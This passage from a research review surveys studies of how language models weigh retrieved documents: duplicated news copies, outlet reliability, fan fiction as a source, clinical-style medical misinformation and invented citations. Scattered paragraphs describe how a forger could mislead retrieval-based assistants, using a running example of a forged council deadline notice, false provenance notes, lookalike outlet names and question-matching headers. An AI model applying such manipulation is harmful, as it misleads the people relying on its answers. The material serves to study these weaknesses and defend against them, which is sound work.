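Rewording doesn't reliably remove the effect. Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres that restated the same three facts from one fictional advertising campaign. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one added 10 to 27 points in three models but subtracted 4 points in Mistral-7B.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared the effect of different documents with that of reworded copies of a single document. He collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and about nine web documents for each. For a random sample of these questions, he gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answer. Different documents changed between 62.9% and 67.6% of the answers, while reworded copies changed between 69.8% and 76.5%.

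However, when an answer did change, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. The rewordings became more effective than the different documents only as more were added. A GPT-4o model wrote the rewordings, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models, so repetition alone may not explain the advantage.

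The advantage shrank when the prompt already contained one document for each side. Llama-3.1-70B then responded more to different documents than to rewordings, although some smaller models still sometimes responded more to rewordings. This suggests that deliberately retrieving opposing documents could help.

When given all the documents for a question, Naphade's models agreed with the majority 68% to 73% of the time. Following the majority may be sensible if the documents are independent, but it makes a model depend heavily on what the search returns. In an extreme case, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the correct answer to health questions only 26% of the time when most of the retrieved documents had their facts inverted. With the most misleading kind of document, the figure was 4%.

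### Training a model to discount copies

Since instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues trained a model to answer as if the copies weren't there. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Both started as Gemma-3-4B, but only the student changed. It saw pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of them repeated a table, and training minimised

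loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without copy, student without copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher without copy, student with copy)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student when a copy moves it away from the answer the teacher gave without one.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government offices and social media users, which it had not seen in training. In the test of government against no source, the effect of a copy fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a 79.2% reduction. The preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of its original size. When social media users replaced the unsourced table, the effect of a copy fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The preference for government was 9.1 points after training, so a copy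 still offset most of it.

These results come from one small model, and the prompts also told the trained model to assess the credibility of the sources, so the results aren't due to training alone. The test used single-letter answers and exact copies of short tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would work just as well in that case. They don't know whether the method works on ordinary web pages, where copies differ in wording and layout. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, including any errors in it.

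### Copied news reports

Copies are common outside experiments. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a low estimate, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many matching articles were missing from it. In 150 of the matched pairs, 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with a common owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared text such as login pages. (An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a subset.)

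To see how models respond to such copies, Metales and colleagues showed four of them short reports of claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted. Except where marked in the table, each report came from a different invented outlet.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
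|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since the reports were their only information. Accepting a single report is therefore not clearly a mistake. The evidence of bias is that acceptance rose when the models saw three copies of a report instead of one. This rise was large in Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, and the rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. But when the models could also answer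 "Unsure", Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies.

Adding copies didn't always make models accept more claims. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it accepted 93% of claims when the prompt contained three copies and seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers were cut off before they reached a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%.

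Llama's result of zero with three copies from one outlet seems to conflict with the experiment on repeated tables, in which a second copy from the same user shifted every model, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two rival values, while Metales and colleagues let them reject the only value given. Metales and colleagues also used single sentences instead of tables, and a compressed version of Llama. The number of named outlets clearly matters in some settings, so the finding that a second source adds little may not hold beyond conflicts between tables.

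Attributing the three copies to well-known news outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News) didn't increase acceptance either. Acceptance fell to 55% in phi4 and 50% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't change significantly in the other two models.

### Notes about where reports came from

The note in the table said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Llama and phi4 accepted about as many claims with the note as without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 76% to zero, when it should have fallen only to 64%, the level for one report. Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. When it could answer "Unsure", it always did, which is easier to defend than rejecting the claims.

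A false note could therefore lead a model to reject true news. When three reports used different words, Pro accepted all the claims, but only 36% of them when a note called the reports rewrites of one story. A note falsely describing copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. So Pro responded only to the note that gave a reason for doubt. This protects against some lies, but somebody could still try to make an assistant disregard the council's real deadline by attaching a note saying that every page giving it had copied the same press release.

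The table of origins listed each report's outlet and the wire story it came from, with no instruction about what to conclude. It reduced acceptance more than the note did in Llama and Flash, had about the same effect in Pro and made no significant difference in phi4.

### Models that train on copied news

Copies could also affect what a model learns. Metales and colleagues simulated a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that keeps training on a stream of news claims. In the main test, each lie had one original report and ten exact copies. The researchers compared rules for choosing which claims the model should train on.

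With no filter, it made little difference whether the model trained on every copy or on each claim once. It absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people in one case and 83% in the other, a gap within the margin of error. This may be partly because training regularly replayed claims the model had already accepted, so a claim that arrived once could come up again. Metales and colleagues also cite Churina and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's beliefs changed much more often as the share of false claims in its training text grew.

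Copies did more harm when they influenced the decision to accept a claim. A rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie but only 25% of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. Requiring two separate sources was little better. The copy detector missed each copy with 8% probability, and a single miss made a lie appear to have a second source. With ten copies, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, which matches the share of copied lies the rule accepted.

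A better approach was to have another model judge each claim after seeing only one report from each group of copies. With phi4 as the judge, the share of copied lies accepted fell from 57% to 33%, and the share of lies about invented people that the trained model learned fell from 83% to 51%. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points with any of the four judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, because removing copies does little to help a judge that accepts the first report it sees.

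The original detector compared short runs of words, so it linked none of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. The researchers added a test of whether a later report contained new names, numbers or quotations. The new test caught 91% of the rewrites, but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had reworked a common source and added their own details.

In a final test, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter had also invented new details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2, which had been accepting some true claims because they were repeated. The filter made almost no difference when two sources independently reported the same lie, because neither report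 was a copy of the other. Phi4 accepted 61% of those lies with the filter and 62% without it.

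## Whether models track how reliable a source really is

After a filter has removed the copies, a model still has to decide how far to trust each remaining source. Schuster and colleagues found in their experiment with invented sources that most models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals. But a general preference for newspapers doesn't help a model choose between two real newspapers in its search results when one of them is often wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to outlets with better reliability ratings.

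The researchers chose 132 real news sites, 22 from each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity, so they could measure the two effects separately. Each site's reliability score combines the ratings of several organisations. Its popularity score comes from PageRank, which measures how much other sites link to it.

All 4,248 questions had numeric answers. Some came from trivia collections or real search queries. Others were about statistics that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. The researchers asked a model a question, told it that one of the outlets had given a number, and asked again. The number was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so roughly one claim in five was true. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.

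### Three measures and a worked trial

Suppose, in an invented trial, that a country had 30 pupils per teacher and the model first answers 40. The researchers double the true figure and tell the model that a certain outlet said 60. The model now answers 50. Two numbers describe this trial:

update = |first answer − second answer| = |40 − 50| = 10

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth| = |40 − 30| − |60 − 30| = −20

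The improvement is negative because adopting the outlet's number would have made the answer worse, by 20. Across many trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues then calculate

source discernment = ρ(update, reliability of the source)

truth discernment = ρ(update, improvement)

correct defence = 1 − P(second answer ≠ first answer, given that the first was true and the claim was not)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities are unrelated. A model has source discernment if it changes its answers more for reliable outlets, and truth discernment if it changes them more for claims that would bring it closer to the truth. The invented trial doesn't count towards correct defence, because the first answer was wrong. If the model had started at 30 and kept that answer after being given 60, the trial would have counted as a success.

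A change of 10 means something different for pupils per teacher than for a national budget. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier but different outlets, and calculated how often the more reliable outlet produced the larger change. They call this reliability propensity. A model unaffected by reliability would score 0.5. If a less reliable outlet had also said 60 and moved the model's answer only from 40 to 44, that pair would raise the model's score.

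Even an ideal model wouldn't reach a source discernment of 1, because the size of a change also depends on the question and on how implausible the claim is. The researchers also varied accuracy independently of reliability, so the reliable outlets in the experiment were wrong about as often as the unreliable ones. Favouring the reliable outlets would not have improved the models' scores, though it is still sensible outside the experiment.

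The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users about whether they wanted models to behave this way. Each participant read a description and an example of each principle and rated it on a nine-point scale. The shares who agreed were 95.8% for source discernment, 93.0% for truth discernment and 84.3% for correct defence. The source discernment figure comes from only 144 people because the researchers corrected the wording of an example partway through. Depending on the principle, 73.6% to 87.6% said they would trust a chatbot less if it violated the principle, and similar shares said they would use it less.

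These principles are hard to disagree with because the examples told participants which source was reliable and which answer was true. The survey also recorded only what they said they would do.

### Models barely distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones

The table shows results for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
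|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | 0.51 | −0.043 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | 0.51 | −0.007 | 0.54 |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Popularity had a larger effect than reliability, with an overall correlation of 0.07 against 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. But both effects are tiny. Popularity accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in how the updates rank and reliability for about 0.1%, based on the squared correlations.

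The reliability propensities may slightly understate how well the models can track reliability. The researchers count a tie as half a success, and ties are probably common because the model didn't change its answer in nearly half of all trials. If 70% of the pairs were ties, for example, a score of 0.52 would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the larger change in about 57% of the remaining pairs, which would still be a weak preference.

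The models kept 72% of their correct answers when a false claim contradicted them. When they started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth about as often as towards it (22.1% and 21.3% of all trials, respectively). Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably showed negative truth discernment because it readily adopted whatever number it saw. A model that starts near the truth and adopts every claim will change its answer most when the claim is furthest from the truth.

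Newer models did better on truth discernment and correct defence in every comparison, and larger models did better in three of four. Source discernment did not consistently improve with newer or larger models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 0.028 and 0.022 higher than their smaller versions, but GPT-5 and the larger Qwen model showed no gain over theirs. GPT-5 also scored 0.025 lower than GPT-4o. The researchers suggest this may be because a model can judge whether a number is plausible by reasoning, but to judge an outlet it needs knowledge of that outlet, which training may not supply.

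External claims were also less useful when the models' initial answers were less accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, initial accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratio of good changes to bad ones. A model that hasn't learned the closing date of a small council's grant scheme, for example, has little to check a retrieved date against.

### "Verified" can refer to the quotation or to the claim

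A model could reasonably ignore the outlet's name in these trials, because the prompt contains only an unverified claim that the outlet gave the number. To test this explanation, Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the wording for GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and "verified that" the outlet "says the answer is" the number. In another, they presented the number as a search result with the outlet's name in front.

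| Model | Original wording | "Verified" | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

None of these source discernment scores differed significantly from zero, and neither new wording's score differed significantly from the original's. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.044, so the test could have missed a small improvement but probably not a large one.

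In this prompt, "verified" means only that the outlet really published the number, not that the number is right or that anyone at the outlet checked it. Even the attribution was only an assertion, since the model had not searched for anything. The line on the Ardmouth notice, "date verified by the Grants Office", is a stronger claim because it means that someone checked the date itself. An assistant that had read the forged notice could truthfully report that it had verified that the notice gives 31 May, and a reader could easily conclude that the date was correct.

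### Rating a source and using the rating

Low source discernment could mean that models lack information about which outlets are reliable, or that they have it and don't use it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer. In the same prompt, they told it to change its answer significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for less reliable ones.

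With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089, about three times the usual level but still low. The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were only moderately accurate. The models also followed their own ratings only in part, as the correlation between the ratings and the size of the updates was 0.46.

The figure of 0.46 may be too high. The models rated the outlets after seeing the claim, so an implausible number could have led a model both to rate the outlet poorly and to change its answer very little. That would be reasonable, but it isn't the same as using what the model knows about the outlet's record. This could also help explain why source discernment was only 0.089, rather than the roughly 0.19 expected from multiplying 0.41 by 0.46.

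Asking models to check whether their first answer was correct improved correct defence, and asking them to reason step by step improved both measures of truth discernment. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also made the models change their answers too much and give up more correct ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions as an easy measure for assistants that search the web. The Bayesian result shows that these instructions also need testing for their effect on correct answers.

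### Fan fiction as a source of facts

The 132 sites were all news sites, and some of the differences between them are subtle. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025; SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy) used sources that differ much more obviously. A language model wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial rants. Each document came with a web address, except the rants, which had an unknown source.

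The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a factual question, but the only relevant document is untrustworthy, so the right response is "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and fails if the summary includes the unreliable document's fact. The prompt also contains unrelated web pages, and it always includes an instruction to evaluate the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

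The failure rates below are percentages for fan fiction, with *Britannica* as the reliable source in the second and third tasks.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| o3-mini | 98.3 | 4.2 | 26.2 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

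When fan fiction was the only source, almost every model repeated its figure as fact. The instruction may be partly responsible, because "less trustworthy" is a comparison and the prompt contained no better source on the subject. But the models could have answered "I don't know", and only Gemini did so at all often.

The same models did much better when the two documents disagreed, especially those that reason before answering (Gemini and the three whose names begin with "o"). This suggests that they recognise the difference in quality. Summaries were harder, presumably because the two documents contained different facts and a model could include both without contradicting itself.

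Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models correctly identified the better sources when asked directly. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source" that should be used with caution. Its final summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction, though it hedged by writing that the agency "may" run it.

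The researchers also tested models on 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give Reuters' version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%. Most of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers, which it gave about 22% of the time. When asked to explain these answers, it usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

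Size made little difference within a model family. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was clearly better than the 4-billion version only at rejecting unattributed documents that contradicted a reliable one. The tested models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer assistants rely more on reasoning, which helped in this test. The failure rates may therefore not apply to the assistants people use in late 2026.

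### Preferences among real outlets

Models can strongly prefer some real outlets to others without those preferences matching the outlets' reliability. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar from one model to another, while the smallest models had weaker ones.

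The researchers then had the models choose among real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article was chosen more often under a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

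*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that models cited left-leaning outlets more often than conventional search systems did, because of the outlet's identity rather than the article's slant. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers asked models to fact-check claims using ten outlets. Of those ten, ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most. Gemini went outside the list 99.4% of the time.

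None of this shows that the preferences are wrong. An outlet's political leaning doesn't measure its accuracy, and a model that favours accurate outlets could end up favouring one side. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, and some of them look sensible. When choosing between research papers, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health, but only 19% of the time for papers about computer vision.

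Other results are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under the organisation's X handle. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. These inconsistencies suggest that the preference depends partly on the form of the name. A forger could exploit this by using a name that resembles a respected outlet's.

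In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search on a user's behalf for products, hotels and research papers that met a list of requirements. When the item from a preferred source met one fewer requirement than the item from a disfavoured source, the models still chose the preferred source's item about two-thirds of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured source, they almost never chose it.

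Hiding the source, filling in missing information about the items, and using a prompt that countered the models' preconceptions about the sources each weakened the preference. The prompt may have worked where the general instruction about news outlets failed because it addressed a specific assumption. But shopping and news are different tasks, and these experiments didn't test whether the preferred sources were more accurate.

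### Why a model can rank sources and still weigh them badly

The findings seem to conflict. Most models rank invented government offices above social media users. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Mini strongly preferred some real outlets to others, yet scored only 0.036 on source discernment. Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict.

Telling a government office from a social media user, or an encyclopedia from a fan fiction site, requires only recognising the type of source, which is often clear from the name. Telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one requires knowledge of the particular site, and a model may have read very little about an obscure one.

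The tasks also differ in how the model has to use a source. When a model must choose between two conflicting claims and nothing else separates them, even a slight preference for one source can decide the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues instead gave the model one outside claim and measured how far it moved from its own answer, which depends on how much weight it gives the source. A model can rank sources correctly and still give them nearly equal weight, as Gemma-3-4B did with government offices and social media users.

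The fan fiction results show this difference within a single experiment, since o3's ability to recognise a poor source helped mainly when a better one was available.

A model's preferences among outlets also need not match how accurate they are. Khan and colleagues measured whether models favour certain outlets, while source discernment measures whether they favour outlets with good reliability ratings. A model that favours famous outlets could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

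The outcome in Ardmouth therefore depends heavily on what the search returns. If it returns only the forged notice, the model has no better page to use and will probably repeat 31 May. If it also returns the council's own page, a preference for government sources can help only if the model can identify which page is really the council's.

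## False statements in official-looking text

A model that prefers government pages still has to identify them, and it may have little to go on except how they are written. It can then treat a document's form as a credential even when the document names no source. The Ardmouth notice has an official heading, a reference number and the word "verified", and clinical prose or a list of references could have the same effect. There is some reason to expect models to respond to form, since a steering vector built from writing style alone changed how much small models deferred to a job title.

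### False advice in discharge notes

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, tested 20 models on texts that contained false medical claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of the study, describes three collections of texts. For the first, two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. For the second, physicians picked 140 false claims from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third consisted of short invented cases that two physicians had checked.

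The base prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, and the researchers counted a false claim as accepted if the model did not flag it. They then repeated every case in ten other framings, each modelled on a known fallacy. According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the appeal to popularity stated that many people supported the claim, and the appeal to authority began "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms the following statement".

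| Texts | False claims accepted with the base prompt | Effect of adding an appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 46.1% | Increase |
| Forum posts | 8.9% | No material change |
| Invented cases | Low | Increase |
| All three | About 32% | Increase of about 3 points |

The rates for notes and posts come from Dennstädt, and the overall rate comes from Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The overall rate depends on the mix of texts, and it could hardly be as high as 32% unless discharge notes made up more than half of the trials.

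Larger models usually accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and Gemma-3-4B more than 60%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, apart from MediPhi, which accepted 0% only because it refused to answer almost everything.

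Reports of the study differ on its size. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the institution that led the work, and Reuters both give more than a million prompts, but the press release gives nine models and Reuters gives 20. The right figures are almost certainly 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, which appear in the more detailed accounts of the method and in a commentary from *The Lancet* that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*. If the prompts were spread evenly, nine of the 20 models would have answered about 1.5 million of them, so the press release may describe a subset or an earlier version of the study.

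### Whether the clinical style was responsible

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that whether a claim is correct matters less for these models than "how it is written." This has become the popular interpretation of the study. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites it as documenting "clinical language shielding", in which medical wording protects a false claim from scrutiny.

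The 37-point gap between discharge notes and forum posts is weaker support for Klang than it seems, because the two collections differed in content as well as style. Dennstädt writes that the notes contained the same or similar false information, which doesn't fit the design. The posts repeated existing rumours, including one about putting garlic in the rectum. The physicians made up the errors in the notes, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Training data probably includes many rebuttals of popular rumours, and the milk advice sounds much less strange than the garlic rumour. A false line in a discharge note is also surrounded by accurate ones, whereas a forum post may contain little besides the rumour.

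The invented cases are a useful comparison because they were also clinical texts. If medical wording were enough to get a false claim past the models, acceptance should have been high there as well, but it was low. (The cases were short, and may have been less formal than a real discharge note.)

*MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, also doesn't separate the style of a text from the kind of error it contains. Models were better at recognising that a text contained an error if the text was fabricated misinformation than if it was an encyclopedia article. But the misinformation contained exaggerated falsehoods and the encyclopedia articles contained subtler inaccuracies, so the models may have been responding to the kind of error. The style of the text made less difference when the models had to point to the wrong words.

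Omar and colleagues did vary the framing while keeping the claim fixed. Their results are weak evidence for deference, as an explicit endorsement from a senior clinician raised acceptance by only about three points overall. The authority that hospital notes already carry doesn't seem to explain this small effect, because the endorsement also made no material difference to forum posts, where acceptance had plenty of room to rise.

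This is far smaller than the effect a physician's endorsement had on DeepSeek in Mammen and colleagues' experiment. The difference in tasks probably matters. Mammen's models had to choose an exam answer, while Omar's were told to look for errors, and a model doing that may treat an unnamed clinician's endorsement as suspicious. The appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from about a third to about an eighth.

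Some difference in scepticism between hospital notes and forums is also reasonable. Suppose 1% of recommendations in real discharge notes are wrong and 50% of health claims on a forum are. If a model detects an oddity that is three times as common in false claims as in true ones, the probability that the claim is false rises to 75% on the forum but only to about 3% in the note. The model should flag the forum claim and could reasonably let the recommendation in the note pass, even though the evidence against each was equally strong. This justification is weaker in this experiment because the model had been asked to find errors, and because a wrong recommendation can do more harm in a discharge note than in a forum post.

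### A missed error is not the same as bad advice

The base prompt asked models to find errors, so the 46.1% is how often they missed them, not how often they volunteered false advice in conversation. A patient who asks how to treat a bleeding oesophagus gives the model no note to copy from, so the model might never suggest cold milk. But a doctor who asks for a summary of the note hasn't told the model to check it, so an assistant doing ordinary work could miss more errors than these models did.

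According to the *Lancet* commentary, all the prompts contained fabricated information. A model that flagged every text as false would have scored perfectly, so the test can't show how often the models would have flagged good advice. This also makes the result for popularity hard to interpret, since the framing may have helped models detect false claims or just made them more likely to flag any claim, true or false.

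In the benchmark *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed models false passages and asked whether each was misinformation. When the passages contradicted simple facts that the models already knew, Qwen2.5-3B recognised 73.5% of them as false, Qwen2.5-7B only 14.2%, and the 14-billion-parameter version 68.9%. The models probably differed in how readily they answered yes, rather than in how well they could recognise misinformation, but only a set of true passages could have shown that.

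### Changing the style and keeping the claim

A better test of style presents the same claim in different kinds of writing. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, did this with real web pages. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find passages arguing for each side. A model read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and answered using only those two. The researchers paired each passage with several from the other side, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

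They then had another model edit the passages that argued for "yes". Some edits added scientific references or made the writing more technical, objective or confident. Others made the passage more obviously relevant to the question, sometimes just by adding the opening line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

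Compared with the control, changes in style either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, while changes in relevance raised it substantially. In the unedited passages, similarity to the question also strongly predicted winning for every model except GPT-4, for which this analysis had only 38 passages. Models' ratings of a passage's credibility, on a scale from one to five, did little to predict whether the passage would win.

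This experiment suggests that references and a sober tone do little to make a model accept a text. A forger in Ardmouth would gain more by putting "When do applications for flood repair grants close?" at the top of the page than by adding a reference number. But the experiment is limited as a test of style because the models date from 2023 and some of the edits changed more than style. For example, one text said a landline was "probably more secure" than a mobile phone, and the objective rewrite said it "may" offer more secure communication. That is a weaker claim, which could make the rewrite win less often.

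The models also received the passages as plain text, without page headings, web addresses or visual design, which Wan and colleagues note is common in systems with retrieval. The Ardmouth crest would not reach the model in such a system, though it might still persuade a resident who opened the page.

Peng and colleagues had a model write each false claim in six styles. Three were formal (a Wikipedia entry, a scientific reference text and technical language) and three were more narrative or subjective (a news report, a blog and confident language). The tested models read one of the passages and then answered a multiple-choice question. The Wikipedia and scientific styles misled them more on simple questions, such as which country someone is a citizen of. The news and confident styles misled them more on questions that take two steps, such as when the director of a certain film died.

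Formal passages may have misled the models more on simple questions partly because of Wan's relevance effect. They shared more wording with the question, with an average overlap score of about 3.5 against 2.8. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in overlap was even wider on the two-step questions (3.5 against 2.5), where formal passages misled the models less. The size of either effect is unclear because Peng and colleagues rescaled the results in their charts to make the differences between styles easier to see. The models were very susceptible to false text in general. On simple questions they had answered correctly without help, they relied on their own knowledge less than 20% of the time.

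Newer models aren't consistently more likely to believe text in a formal style either. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 genuine celebrity stories as hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labeled 10% of them fake both before and after the rewrite, although its verdict changed on six. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 22% to 32%, but that increase comes from seven new mistakes and two corrections, which could easily be chance. The test also used only true stories, so a formal style might still make models more likely to believe false ones.

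Some results do suggest that tone matters. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that an assertive tone had the largest effect of the user-driven factors tested, and that commercial models were more influenced by misinformation in definitive, authoritative wording. The wording in that study came from the user, so it is difficult to tell whether the models were agreeing with the user or deferring to expert-sounding text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used 74 Japanese videos, suggests that institutional and technical terms may lead models to judge a medical video genuine. None of these experiments varied the word "verified" or a reference number by itself, so it is unknown how much those features of the Ardmouth notice contribute.

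### Invented references

References are the easiest of these credentials to test, because researchers can attach one to a claim without rewriting it. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) did this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, using true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They gave seven models claims with a real citation, an invented one or none, and had another model judge whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning false or made-up content.

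For false claims, the effect of an invented citation depended on the model. It lowered the error rate by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. It raised the error rate by less than 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made almost no difference in DeepSeek V3.2.

Invented citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 22.3 points in Llama, 19.6 in GPT, 15.0 in Claude, 10.2 in Gemma 4 31B, and between 3 and 4 in the other three. Two models did worse in another condition, according to Khurana and colleagues' own figures, although they call this one the worst for every model. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, was wrong about 42.2% of false claims without a citation and only 24.1% of true claims with an invented one.

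The researchers describe the errors on true claims as a failure under "authority pressure", which is odd because the citation supported those claims. A model that deferred to the citation would have accepted true claims more often. Llama, Claude and GPT made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as one would expect if a strange citation made them doubt any claim it was attached to.

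Such doubt may be partly justified. Half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, and a medical paper is an odd source for a point of law. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. The scoring may add to the problem, since it uses the same hallucination label whether a model denied the claim or accepted it and made something up about the source.

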